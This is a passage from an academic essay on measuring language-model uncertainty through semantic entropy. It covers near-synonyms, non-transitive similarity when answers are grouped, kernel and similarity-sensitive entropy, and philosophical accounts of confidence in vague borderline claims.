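The classification is more useful here than a similarity score because it identifies what a speaker might be undecided about.

| Pair | Main difference | Possible doubt behind a switch |
|---|---|---|
| "begin" and "commence" | Formality | Which style to use |
| "slim" and "skinny" | Attitude to someone's build | Whether to be complimentary or critical |
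| "error" and "blunder" | Stupidity, blame and attitude | How foolish or culpable the act was, or how harshly to describe it |
| "killed" and "murdered" | Whether the killing was an intentional crime | What happened, or how much of it to report |

A switch between "begin" and "commence" is the clearest case, since it gives no reason to suspect doubt about fact. "Slim" and "skinny" are less clear than the table suggests. Cruse noticed that when one person calls Arthur mean, another can answer, "No, he's just careful with his money." He concluded that such evaluations belong at least partly to a word's truth conditions. "Skinny" may work the same way if it implies that someone is unhealthily thin. A switch between "slim" and "skinny" could then reflect doubt about the person's health as well as about tact.

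"Murdered" is more specific than "killed", but both can be correct, because anyone who was murdered was also killed. When a model alternates between them, the wording alone doesn't show whether the model is uncertain that the killing was a murder or has that information and sometimes leaves it out.

A speaker can also switch between near-synonyms because no single word fits. Edmonds and Hirst observe that "blunder" implies stupidity and "mistake" implies misconception, but no English word for an error implies both. A speaker who knew that an error had involved both might alternate between the two words. So even when the difference between two words is factual, switching between them doesn't prove that the speaker doubts the facts.

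Given a description of John ordering an alcoholic to say something untrue, the program I-Saurus can produce 960 different sentence plans. One result is "John orders a drunkard to tell a fib", while another uses the plainer words "alcoholic" and "lie". If each plan gave a different sentence and the program chose among them at random, the string entropy would be log₂ 960, or about 9.9 bits, even with no doubt about the situation. But "fib" implies that the untruth was trivial and "drunkard" is pejorative, and neither idea is in the basic description. Word choice alone can therefore add claims that the speaker has no grounds for.

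### Strict and loose sameness

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a wrong dose of medicine. In five it says that the nurse made an error, in two a mistake, in two a blunder and in one a slip. The entropy of these answers depends on which of the four words the grouping treats as equivalent.

| What separates two answers | Groups | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in nuance | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.76 |
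| Whether the word usually implies stupidity | 8, 2 | 0.72 |
| Whether the word clearly implies an accident | 9, 1 | 0.47 |
| Only a difference in the core meaning | 10 | 0 |

Strict sameness makes the model look quite uncertain because it counts differences in nuance as doubt, even though all ten answers agree that the nurse did something wrong. Loose sameness makes the model look completely certain, which can hide disagreement about what the answers imply. If the user is shown "a blunder", the model will seem certain of an accusation that appeared in only two of the ten samples.

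Current methods don't settle how close two meanings must be to count as the same. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) uses a "placeholder" relation for sameness of meaning and leaves it undefined. Under two-way entailment, "error" and "blunder" should be separate, because every blunder is an error but not every error is a blunder. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would group them together, because it requires entailment in only one direction.

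"Error" and "mistake" are harder to predict. A judge limited to entailment, contradiction and neutral has no label for "sometimes implies", and its overall accuracy doesn't show how it handles such pairs. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists the choice of grouping as a separate source of uncertainty. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) has analysts state which property they are testing, such as meaning, tone or style, so that the standard of sameness fits the task.

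### Whether only truth conditions matter

One might reply that the dilemma is artificial because confidence is always confidence that something is true. If a nuance can't be true or false, nobody can be more or less confident in it, so a measure of confidence should ignore it.

For purely expressive meaning, this seems right. Cruse compares "Arthur has lost the key" with "Arthur has lost the blasted key", which are true in the same circumstances. Slurs are a more serious example, which Edmonds and Hirst describe as words for a group whose use implies contempt for its members. A model that alternated between a slur and a neutral name wouldn't necessarily be unsure which group it meant. The choice of word matters a great deal, but for reasons unrelated to confidence in the answer.

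The reply also works when the nuance is part of a word's definition. A lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, whereas somebody can tell an untruth out of ignorance. Suppose a model's answers alternate between calling a minister's statement "a lie" and "an untruth". The model seems confident that the statement was false but may be uncertain whether the minister meant to deceive. Edmonds and Hirst put both words in one cluster, so grouping answers by core meaning would hide this uncertainty. The two words have different truth conditions, so anyone who accepts the reply has to reject such loose grouping.

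"Blunder" is more difficult. If the word only sometimes implies blame, "It was a blunder, but nobody was to blame" may be odd without being contradictory. Blame would then not be among the truth conditions, and by the reply's reasoning we should ignore it. But people who read that the nurse made a blunder may well conclude that she was to blame, and that conclusion is either true or false. A hospital deciding whether to discipline her would want to know how confident the model was that she was to blame.

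In such cases, it is probably best for the hospital to ask about blame separately and measure the model's confidence in that answer, so that each measurement concerns a single claim. But somebody has to notice that "blunder" raises the question of blame. Extending the claim-by-claim method that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would mean listing the claims an answer implies as well as those it states. Two careful people could easily produce different lists, since even lexicographers can say only that a word "sometimes" implies blame.

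## Why similar meaning does not sort answers into groups

A loose standard of sameness may not produce groups at all. Most people would accept that each description in the series "thick fog", "fog", "mist", "haze" and "almost clear" means nearly the same as the next, but few would say that "thick fog" means nearly the same as "almost clear". So "means nearly the same" isn't transitive, because the small differences allowed at each step add up. Exact sameness is transitive because it allows no difference at any step.

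Liu (2025) points out in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* that a relation divides texts into separate groups if and only if it is an equivalence relation. The relation must therefore be transitive. If "fog" and "haze" are both in the same group as "mist", they are also in the same group as each other, however different they are.

Suppose a model describes the weather in the harbour as "fog" with probability 0.4, "mist" with 0.2 and "haze" with 0.4. A judge matches "fog" with "mist" and "mist" with "haze", but not "fog" with "haze". The entropy then depends on how a program uses these three verdicts to group the answers.

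| Procedure | Groups | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer separate | fog; mist; haze | 1.52 |
| Compare with one member of each group, starting from "fog" | fog and mist; haze | 0.97 |
| The same, starting from "haze" | haze and mist; fog | 0.97 |
| The same, starting from "mist" | all three together | 0 |
| Link everything that is connected | all three together | 0 |

The model, its probabilities and the judge's verdicts are the same in every row, and none of the verdicts need be a mistake.

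### How grouping programs handle a chain

The usual program for semantic entropy compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If it takes the samples in the order the model produced them, "mist" comes first in 20% of runs. The program would report no uncertainty in those runs and 0.97 bits in the rest. Kuhn and colleagues found that the matches in their data were usually clear. That is plausible for trivia questions, since names and dates seldom form chains.

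*Propaganda AI* (2025) describes one version of this procedure. The program starts a group with the first unassigned response, adds every later unassigned response that entails that first response and is entailed by it, and never changes an assignment. The paper justifies this by stating that sameness of meaning is transitive. But once the program has put "mist" in a group with "fog", it never compares "mist" with "haze", so it can't detect that the assumption has failed. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues still described the relation behind these methods as symmetric and transitive.

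Fixing the order removes chance from the grouping. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer and works down, comparing each answer with the most probable member of each group. In the harbour case, "fog" and "haze" would each start a group and "mist" would join whichever it matched better, which gives 0.97 bits every time. But suppose "mist" had a probability of 0.4 and the other two had 0.3 each. "Mist" would then come first, and both of the others would join its group. The entropy would be zero, although 60% of the probability would be on two answers that the judge does not match with each other. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes transitivity within a group, but the method needs only a few dozen short model calls per question because it doesn't compare every pair.

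Another way to remove the effect of order is to link every matching pair and treat all answers connected, directly or through other answers, as one group. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about medical images. One version links answers that entail each other and adds a filter against contradictions. Another turns each answer into a vector and links answers whose vectors are similar enough. However, a single intermediate answer can join two large groups that have little in common. The groups in the second version also depend on the similarity threshold, which *HEDGE* sets to whatever value best separates right answers from wrong ones, so a link needn't mean that two answers have the same meaning.

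Liu uses spectral clustering. A language model judges every pair of texts, and the program stores the judgments as links in a network. The program then uses the pattern of links to give each text a position, placing heavily linked texts close together, and groups the texts by position. Liu proves that the resulting entropy approaches the entropy of the true groups as the number of texts grows, even if the language model makes random errors in its judgments.

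The proof assumes that true groups exist. In Liu's model, the judge labels two texts "same" with one probability if they come from the same group and another if they don't. At least one of the three harbour verdicts would then have to be an error. If all three are right, more samples won't help. The program also needs the number of groups. With one group, the harbour entropy is 0, and with three it is 1.52. With two it is 0.97, but "mist" lies exactly halfway between "fog" and "haze", so its group is arbitrary. Liu suggests estimating the number of groups by checking which number best predicts links the program hasn't yet used.

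*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of groups automatically. Its method groups answer vectors around typical answers and looks for groups that are compact and far apart. It tends to split paraphrases, which makes uncertainty look too high. Unless all the vectors are practically identical, it divides the answers into at least two groups, so ten paraphrases of one answer will usually get a positive entropy.

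### The nearest relation that does give groups

Philosophers face the same problem with criteria of identity, which state when two things count as the same. For example, being impossible to tell apart by looking can't, as it stands, be the criterion for two samples having the same perceived colour. Having the same colour is transitive, but a person may be unable to distinguish the first of three samples from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third differ. In *Identity and Discrimination* (1990), Timothy Williamson proposed replacing such a criterion with the equivalence relation closest to it.

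*Closer* (De Clercq and Horsten, 2005) describes his two ways of finding one. The approach from above keeps every match and adds the fewest others needed to make the relation transitive. This always gives exactly one result, the same grouping a program gets by putting answers together whenever a chain of matches connects them. In the harbour case, it puts "fog" with "haze", which is too coarse.

The approach from below only removes matches. It stops when the remaining matches form an equivalence relation and none of the removed ones could be put back without breaking it. This never puts "fog" with "haze", but it usually has several possible results. Here there are two, since "mist" can stay with either "fog" or "haze". Both groupings have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so entropy does not distinguish them. The choice still matters to anyone who wants the model's best answer, because one grouping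 gives "fog" and "mist" a joint probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.6 to "haze" and "mist".

Williamson suggested preferring the result with the fewest groups, but here both results have two groups. He doubted that finer tests would do much better, because the problem is symmetrical, with "two things related to a third thing but not to each other". "Fog" and "haze" are related to "mist" in this way.

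The choice between the approaches from above and below depends on the original relation. The approach from below suits a relation that is necessary but not sufficient for identity. Nearness of meaning seems to be such a relation, since answers with the same meaning are always near in meaning, but answers near in meaning may still differ. This is a reason to prefer groupings that never join answers the judge has kept apart.

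Actual judges are less reliable than this argument requires. An entailment model can reject true paraphrases, as Hoche and colleagues found with answers of very different lengths, so passing its test is neither necessary nor sufficient for two answers to mean the same thing. De Clercq and Horsten allow for such cases by letting the new relation both add and remove matches. They count each change as a mistake and look for the grouping with the fewest changes.

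Their example has five objects, *a* to *e*, and six matching pairs: *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*, *cd* and *de*. If the objects were five equally likely answers, the entropy would depend heavily on the choice of approach.

| Approach | Groups | Changes to the matches | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From above | all five together | 4 added | 0 |
| From below, with the fewest removals | *b*, *c*, *d*; *a*; *e* | 3 removed | 1.37 |
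| Additions and removals allowed | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*; *e* | 1 added, 1 removed | 0.72 |

In the harbour case, adding one match and removing one are equally good if we count mistakes, so a program could count pairs of sampled answers instead. Suppose ten samples contain four of "fog", two of "mist" and four of "haze". Merging everything joins 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of "fog" and "haze" that the judge kept apart, while separating "haze" splits only 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of "mist" and "haze" that the judge matched. By this count two groups are better than one, but "mist" fits equally well with "fog" or "haze". A program could also report the range of entropies over all the acceptable groupings.

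### How well the groups match a person's

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe and colleagues, tests several grouping methods against human judgement. The researchers asked GPT-4-turbo for questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven". An annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer, which left 131. The researchers then sampled 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and an annotator grouped the responses by meaning. The table gives the share of response pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator about whether the two responses belonged together. It separates questions where the annotator found several meanings from those where all 100 responses meant the same.

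| Method | Several meanings | One meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mutual entailment, small entailment model as judge | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 |

DBSCAN groups vectors by following chains of close neighbours, and its radius sets how close neighbours must be. HDBSCAN is a variant that doesn't use a single fixed radius. With a narrow radius, DBSCAN did almost as well as entailment on questions with several meanings. With a wide radius, it did much worse, probably because longer chains joined answers that the annotator had separated.

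On questions with one meaning, where the programs should have kept all the answers together, GPT-4o-mini as judge separated 20% of pairs. If it did this by putting 11 of every 100 responses in a second group, the measured entropy would be about 0.5 bits instead of zero. Small samples make the entropy too low because they miss rare answers. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible entropy isn't evidence that the groups are right.

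For short factual answers, the groups may be good enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a model judge grouped such answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors involved long-winded refusals to answer, which the judge split into several groups.

None of these tests shows what happens when answers form a chain. The annotator had to put every response in one category, so the human standard was a set of separate groups. Questions like the one about Beethoven also have clearly distinct answers. A better test would ask people about each pair of answers separately and count how often their verdicts are not transitive.

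### Measuring similarity without groups

If the answers don't form groups, a measure could use their similarities directly. As a compromise, *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong to several groups in different degrees. If "mist" belongs half to the "fog" group and half to the "haze" group, each group has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. The order of the answers no longer matters, but someone still has to choose how broad the groups should be.

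#### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". In another example, two models each give three groups of answers, with the same probabilities in both models, but the second model's groups are closer in meaning. Semantic entropy is the same for both, but Nikitin and colleagues argue that the second model should count as less uncertain.

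Their method starts by having an entailment model judge every pair of answers in both directions, which gives each pair a weight. In the version that McCabe and colleagues tested, "entailment" adds 1 to the weight, "neutral" adds 0.5 and "contradiction" adds nothing. The weights form a matrix *W*. If *D* is the diagonal matrix that holds the total weight attached to each answer, the program computes

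$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}.$$

*K* is called a heat kernel. Each entry is the amount of heat that would reach one answer from another if heat flowed along the links for a time *t*. So "fog" is somewhat similar to "haze", because both are linked to "mist", but it is more similar to "mist" itself.

The program then rescales *K* so that each of the *N* answers has 1/*N* on the diagonal. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy of the result, which physicists use for quantum states:

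$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

The *λ*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*, which here can't be negative and add up to 1. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the formula gives the discrete version of semantic entropy. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were kept separate and zero if they were merged.

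With the weights above and *t* = 0.3, the value McCabe and colleagues used, ten answers that all contradict one another have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum. Ten answers that all entail one another have 0.22 bits, and ten that are all neutral to one another have 1.87 bits. The large reduction for neutral pairs is hard to interpret because "neutral" covers many near-synonyms but also answers that have nothing to do with each other.

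Nikitin and colleagues report that their method did better than earlier ones across 60 combinations of tasks and models. McCabe and colleagues also found that it flagged wrong answers well. In their ranking of 11 measures, the 95% interval for its rank was first to third, compared with seventh to eleventh for semantic entropy. But ordinary string entropy, which ignores meaning, came third or fourth, so a good rank doesn't show that a measure is based on the right account of similarity.

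#### Similarity-sensitive entropy

A simpler formula comes from ecology. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, recount the argument that Leinster and Cobbold made for it in 2012. A community of very different species is more diverse than a community with the same number of very similar species, even if the species are equally evenly spread. Ricotta and Szeidl had published an entropy of this kind in 2006. Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, write it as

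$$H_z = -\sum_r p(r)\,\log_2 \sum_{r'} z(r,r')\,p(r').$$

Here *p*(*r*) is the probability of an answer *r*, and *z*(*r*, *r*′) is its similarity to another answer *r*′, from 0 for completely different to 1 for equivalent. The inner sum is the probability of *r* plus the probability of every other answer, weighted by its similarity to *r*. If different answers have no similarity, the inner sum is just *p*(*r*), and the formula becomes ordinary entropy.

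If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 and their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum for each is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The entropy is then −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, whereas ordinary entropy would be 1 bit. The ecologists' version converts this into an effective number of types, 1/0.9, or about 1.1 answers instead of 2.

The formula doesn't need transitivity. If matching pairs in the harbour case have a similarity of 1, and "fog" and "haze" have a similarity of 0, the inner sum is 0.6 for both "fog" and "haze" and 1 for "mist". The entropy is then 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.59 bits, whichever answer comes first.

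The result depends on both the formula and the scale used to measure similarity. Two equally likely answers with a similarity of 0.8 have 0.15 bits of uncertainty by this formula and 0.47 by kernel language entropy. Meister and colleagues compare the vectors of two words by their cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Words whose vectors are unrelated, with a cosine of zero, then have a similarity of 0.5, which reduces the uncertainty of an even split between them from 1 bit to 0.42. Liu and colleagues count the steps between two landmarks in a network of concepts and divide 1 by one more than that number. St. Stephen's Cathedral in Vienna has a similarity of 0.25 to another church and 0.2 to the opera house, so the reduction is small and nearly the same for both.

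Meister and colleagues used the formula to predict how long people take to read a word. They mention that in 2024 Cheng and Vlachos used a variant to measure uncertainty over meaning in machine translation. Translation seems a natural use, because a sentence can have many acceptable translations that differ slightly in meaning and don't fall into neat groups.

### Close words and close facts

The main objection to both measures is that they lower the measured uncertainty by the same amount whatever the speaker is unsure about. Ana knows the visibility and alternates between "fog" and "mist", while Ben alternates because he doesn't know it. If the two words have a similarity of 0.8, similarity-sensitive entropy gives both speakers 0.15 bits. That is too much for Ana, who has no doubt about the weather, and far too little for Ben, whose uncertainty about it is 1 bit. The similarity score is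 calculated from the answers alone, so it can't distinguish the two speakers.

The discount can also hide the errors that semantic entropy was meant to catch. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model's answers switched between two variants of a protein. Both the names and the proteins are very similar, so a measure that discounted the difference would rate the model as only slightly uncertain when it was guessing.

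The size of the effect depends on how the answers are compared. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, a sentence encoder gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. At that similarity, an even split between two answers has an entropy of only 0.07 bits. Vectors from inside a language model did little better, with an average of 0.87 for pairs such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Nikitin and colleagues note that their notion of similarity can include any relatedness of meaning, even between opposites. A kernel that counted opposites as similar would make a model look fairly sure even when its answers were split between "safe" and "unsafe". The entailment weights above avoid this as long as the judge recognises the contradiction.

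A defender of graded similarity can reply that confusing two close answers usually matters less. If Ben is unsure whether the visibility is 950 metres or 1,050, a walker loses almost nothing by acting on the wrong figure. Uncertainty between 300 metres and 3,000 would matter much more, and a measure that treats the two cases alike misses a useful difference. On this view, graded similarity can reasonably give Ben a lower uncertainty score because his two answers are close.

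The reply works if the harm from a mistake grows gradually with the size of the mistake, and if the similarity score follows that harm. Distances and temperatures often meet the first condition, but not at a threshold, as when a pilot may land at 1,050 metres but not at 950. Names don't meet it either, since a letter addressed to a neighbour is no more likely to arrive because the neighbour's name is similar. The second condition is harder to check, because general-purpose encoders and entailment models compute their scores without information about the harm a mistake would do.

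Even when both conditions hold, the number is better understood as a rough estimate of how much Ben's doubt matters, because it no longer measures how much doubt he has. Ordinary entropy is 0.15 bits when a model gives one of two answers a probability of about 98%. Someone who read Ben's 0.15 bits as ordinary entropy would therefore expect his answers to be almost always right, though he picks the wrong one half the time.

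The benchmark results for kernel language entropy give this reply little support. Those tests mark each answer as right or wrong, so a near miss usually counts as a full error, and a measure gains nothing by treating it as less serious. The improvement may instead come mainly from reducing the effect of the judge's mistakes about wording. When the judge wrongly rejects a paraphrase, a graded score still gives the two answers some similarity instead of putting them in separate groups.

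## What confidence in a borderline claim could be

A similarity score compares two answers, so it can't settle how confident anyone should be in a single answer that neither clearly fits the facts nor clearly fails to. Ana knows the visibility is exactly 1,000 metres, so if someone asks her, in ordinary English, whether it is foggy, no further fact about the weather would help her. She might be half confident that it is foggy, have no confidence in either answer, or think confidence is the wrong thing to ask about.

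Philosophers have defended all of these positions. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams finds little consensus on what attitude to take toward a claim one knows to be indeterminate, which roughly means that nothing settles whether it is true. The theories differ most clearly when a borderline claim is joined to another claim with "and", so it helps to ask about three sentences: "It is foggy", "It is foggy and it is not foggy", and "It is foggy and the pier is long". Ana also knows the exact length of the pier, which is a borderline case of "long".

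### Vagueness and some things that resemble it

In a borderline case, even a competent speaker who has all the relevant facts can be unsure whether a word applies. Words with borderline cases give rise to the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap:

1. It is foggy when the visibility is 100 metres.
2. If it is foggy at one visibility, it is still foggy when the visibility is one metre greater.
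3. So it is foggy when the visibility is 20 kilometres.

Both premises seem true, but a false conclusion follows from them in 19,900 steps. Anyone who rejects the second premise seems to be saying that a single metre makes the difference between fog and no fog.

Vagueness differs from ambiguity. The driver and the policeman understood "contacts" in different senses, and agreeing on one would have ended the confusion. "Foggy" has borderline cases even when everyone uses it in the same sense. Vagueness also differs from generality, or lack of specificity, which Wright sets aside as a separate phenomenon in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*. "Visibility below 5 kilometres" is general because it covers a wide range of conditions, but it isn't vague, because its boundary is exact.

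Incomplete definitions are harder to classify. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, invents the word "schmall", which applies to people under five foot six and doesn't apply to people over six feet. The definition doesn't cover anyone in between. Wright thinks this gap isn't true vagueness, and several other philosophers also don't count a word as vague if its borderline cases have sharp edges. Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, defends the older view that having borderline cases is enough to make a word vague.

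A speaker can also switch between two words when neither is vague. In 2009 the economist Barton Lipman defined a language as vague if speakers sometimes choose at random between different messages for the same observation. He proved that, when speaker and hearer want the same thing, such a language never does better than a precise one. The speaker has a reason to randomise only if the messages work equally well, and in that case always using the same one would work just as well.

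Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, argue that this definition doesn't capture what makes a word vague. A mathematician might choose at random between "*x* ≤ *y*" and "*y* ≥ *x*", which are equivalent, and neither would be vague. Someone might also call squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half, though a square is a clear case of both. Égré and Spector therefore distinguish making vague use of a word from using a vague word. On their account, a word is vague because its meaning leaves something open, such as how tall a person must be to count as "tall". So Ana's alternating between "fog" and "mist" isn't enough to show that either word is vague.

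### Ignorance of a hidden boundary

Epistemicism is Williamson's view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know. The boundary for "foggy" might be a visibility of 987 metres or 1,024, and the way people use the word somehow fixes it.

*Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane, 2020) explains the appeal of epistemicism before rejecting it. Epistemicists can keep ordinary logic, in which every claim is true or false, and the second premise of the sorites is false at one unknown metre. They think we find this hard to believe because we assume we would know about any boundary our words had. But people are ignorant of plenty of facts, such as the current air pressure. Williamson adds that knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would also have been true in very similar circumstances. A guess about the exact boundary doesn't meet that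 condition.

Ana can still have a credence about something she can't know. If she thinks the line for "foggy" is equally likely to fall on either side of 1,000 metres, her credence that it is foggy should be 0.5, as in Lassiter's model. The other rules of probability also apply, so her credence that it is both foggy and not foggy should be 0. If her credence that the pier is long is also 0.5, and the line for "long" is independent of the line for "foggy", her credence that it is foggy and the pier is long should be 0.25.

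Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds the epistemicist view "beyond belief". Some questions, such as those about certain details of what happens inside a black hole, have answers nobody could ever discover. Whether a moderately wealthy man counts as rich doesn't seem to be one of them, and Field thinks epistemicists blur the difference between a fact we can't check and the absence of any fact.

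Some epistemicists reply that physics stops us from looking inside the black hole, whereas in borderline cases our concepts make knowledge impossible. Field answers that if "borderline" means having no determinate answer, it is true by definition that nobody can know whether it is foggy *given that this is a borderline case*. Epistemicists need the stronger claim that our concepts rule out knowing whether it is foggy given only that the visibility is 1,000 metres. But if there is a fact about whether 1,000 metres counts as foggy, our inability to detect it looks like a limit on our faculties, as with the black hole. An epistemicist could consistently accept the comparison, but would still have to believe in a great many hidden facts about our own words.

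### No confidence in either answer

Field begins with an argument he calls "Williamson's puzzle". Either it is foggy or it isn't. If it is, that is a determinate fact, and if it isn't, that is a determinate fact too. So there is a determinate fact either way. If the argument works, it works for any question, including whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream.

He accepts the first step and rejects the two that follow. "It is determinately foggy" is a stronger claim than "it is foggy". At 1,000 metres it is neither determinately foggy nor determinately not foggy, but it is still true that it is foggy or not foggy.

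One of his examples makes the idea of a missing fact easier to accept. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight. Suppose an object on the moon has more mass than one on the earth but weighs less. Is it "heavier" in the sense people used then? Their usage fitted "has more mass" and "weighs more" about equally well, because the two almost always agree on the earth's surface, so it is hard to believe that only one of them was the right meaning.

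Field doesn't define "determinately" in simpler terms. He describes instead how an ideal thinker would treat claims that might be indeterminate. Let *P* be an ordinary probability function and *DA* the claim that *A* is determinately true. The thinker's credence in *A* is then

$$Q(A) = P(DA).$$

Ana is certain that her case is borderline, so she gives zero probability to its being determinately foggy and zero to its being determinately not foggy. Her credence in each of "it is foggy" and "it is not foggy" is therefore 0. Her credence that it is one or the other is 1, because logic guarantees it. Adding "and" and another claim to "it is foggy" can't raise the credence, so both of the longer test sentences also get 0. If Ana weren't sure that the case was borderline, her credences in the claim and its negation would add up to 1 minus her probability that the case was borderline. Credences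 of this kind follow Glenn Shafer's rules for belief functions.

A credence of 0 normally means being certain that a claim is false, but Ana rejects the negation just as firmly. Field mentions that we could also describe such an attitude as a range, from the credence in the claim to 1 minus the credence in its negation. Ana's range would be 0 to 1. Williams's own answer similarly uses imprecise credence, in which a person has a range of probabilities instead of one.

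Field discusses the objection that if Ana accepts that it is foggy or not foggy, it is odd to call it a mistake for her to wonder which. He replies that this seems odd only because we assume that anyone who uses ordinary logic must also use ordinary probabilities. His model shows that a thinker can consistently use ordinary logic without ordinary probabilities. He gives a similar reply to the complaint that *A* and *DA* always get the same credence, even though *DA* is the stronger claim. Ana can still disbelieve them to different degrees. She can be certain that it is not determinately foggy while having zero credence that it is not foggy.

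These replies show that the attitude is coherent, but they are less convincing as a description of how people react. Wright imagines a line of soldiers marching past, each slightly shorter than the last. Our confidence that they are tall declines gradually until we are equally drawn to either answer. Field can explain some of this decline as growing doubt about whether a soldier is determinately tall. But once Ana is sure that 950 and 1,050 metres are both borderline, her credence in fog should be 0 at both on Field's view, yet she would probably be readier to say "foggy" at 950. Field would have to treat that readiness as something other than belief.

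### Truth in degrees

Degree theorists hold that a claim can be partly true. "It is foggy" might be true to degree 0.5 at 1,000 metres and 0.45 at 1,050. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, describes and criticises a theory of this kind by Nicholas J. J. Smith, who says that credence is expected truth value. Suppose a person's probabilities for the possible states of the world are *P*(*w*), and the claim *S* is true to degree *S*(*w*) in each. Then

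$$\text{credence in } S = \sum_w P(w)\,S(w).$$

Ana is certain of the state, so her credence is the degree of truth, 0.5. An observer who thought 300 metres and 1,000 metres were equally likely would have a credence of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If every possible state makes the claim wholly true or wholly false, the formula gives an ordinary probability, so the same formula covers both vagueness and ignorance. Williams says in *Classicism and Indeterminacy* that philosophers can argue for the principle behind the formula in several ways.

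In Smith's theory, a sentence formed with "and" is only as true as its least true part, and a negation's degree of truth is 1 minus that of the claim it negates. If "it is foggy" and "the pier is long" are each true to degree 0.5, then "it is foggy and it is not foggy" is also true to degree 0.5, as is "it is foggy and the pier is long".

Dorothy Edgington, also a degree theorist, rejects these rules and gives degrees of truth the same structure as probabilities. On her view, "It is foggy and it is not foggy" is true to degree 0, and the sentence about the pier is true to degree 0.25. If credence followed these degrees, Ana's three figures would match the epistemicist's, but there would be no hidden boundary.

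Stephen Schiffer objects that degree theorists must say it is definitely wrong to call a borderline claim true, even though we feel some temptation to do so. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, replies that "it is true that it is foggy" can have the same degree of truth as "it is foggy". If that degree is 0.5, calling the claim true is as correct as calling it false, which would explain why we feel pulled both ways.

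#### Keefe's objections

Keefe thinks that Smith's formula leaves no room for differences of judgement. Suppose Bob is a little more generous with the word "tall" than Cam, and both know the exact height of Tek, who is borderline tall. It is natural to say that Bob has a higher credence that Tek is tall. But in Smith's theory each of them must have a credence equal to the actual degree of truth of "Tek is tall", so their credences can't differ.

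One could reply that the standard theory of credence also relies on objective truth values, since it counts a claim as plainly true or false in each possible state of the world. Keefe seems right to answer that in the standard theory people can still differ in how likely they think each state is. Bob and Cam agree completely about the state, so under Smith's formula they have nothing left to disagree about. Smith could say that the formula describes the credence people ought to have, and that either Bob or Cam has made a mistake. But then it wouldn't describe their actual states of mind, and Keefe doubts that it would be a good guide to action either.

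Smith takes a degree of belief to be the strength of a person's tendency to act as if the claim were true. He argues that this tendency must have a single overall strength, because nobody can back away slowly from a dog and run from it screaming at the same time. Keefe adapts an example of Edgington's to show that equal degrees of belief can come with different tendencies to act. A person who wants coffee may have no tendency to reach for a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, but might gladly try a drink that had an even chance of being coffee. The person's credence that the drink is coffee is 0.5 in both cases.

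Bets raise the same problem. Smith himself says that people shouldn't bet on a claim they know to be borderline, because nothing would settle the bet. So a credence of 0.5 would justify an even-money bet on a coin toss but no bet on a borderline claim about fog. A person has to know whether her 0.5 comes from ignorance or vagueness before she can act on it, which defeats much of the purpose of combining the two in one number. Smith has also described bets that pay out in proportion to how true the claim is, but Keefe replies that these are unworkable because nobody could settle how much to pay.

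Keefe concludes that no single theory will describe our attitudes to borderline cases of a vague term F. Sometimes we don't believe that the thing is F, sometimes we partly believe it, and sometimes we just call the thing "F-ish". We only occasionally have anything like an exact degree of belief.

### A second kind of partial belief

Schiffer agrees that Ana partly believes it is foggy, but he thinks this attitude, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief, is different from partly believing that it will rain tonight. Wright lists several differences. Ordinary partial belief is a response to ignorance, and we could have it even if our language were perfectly precise. It also goes with beliefs about what is likely, and with the thought that better evidence would help. When a borderline-tall soldier marches past in plain view, we don't think better evidence exists, and it would be strange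 to call him less *likely* to be tall than the man in front.

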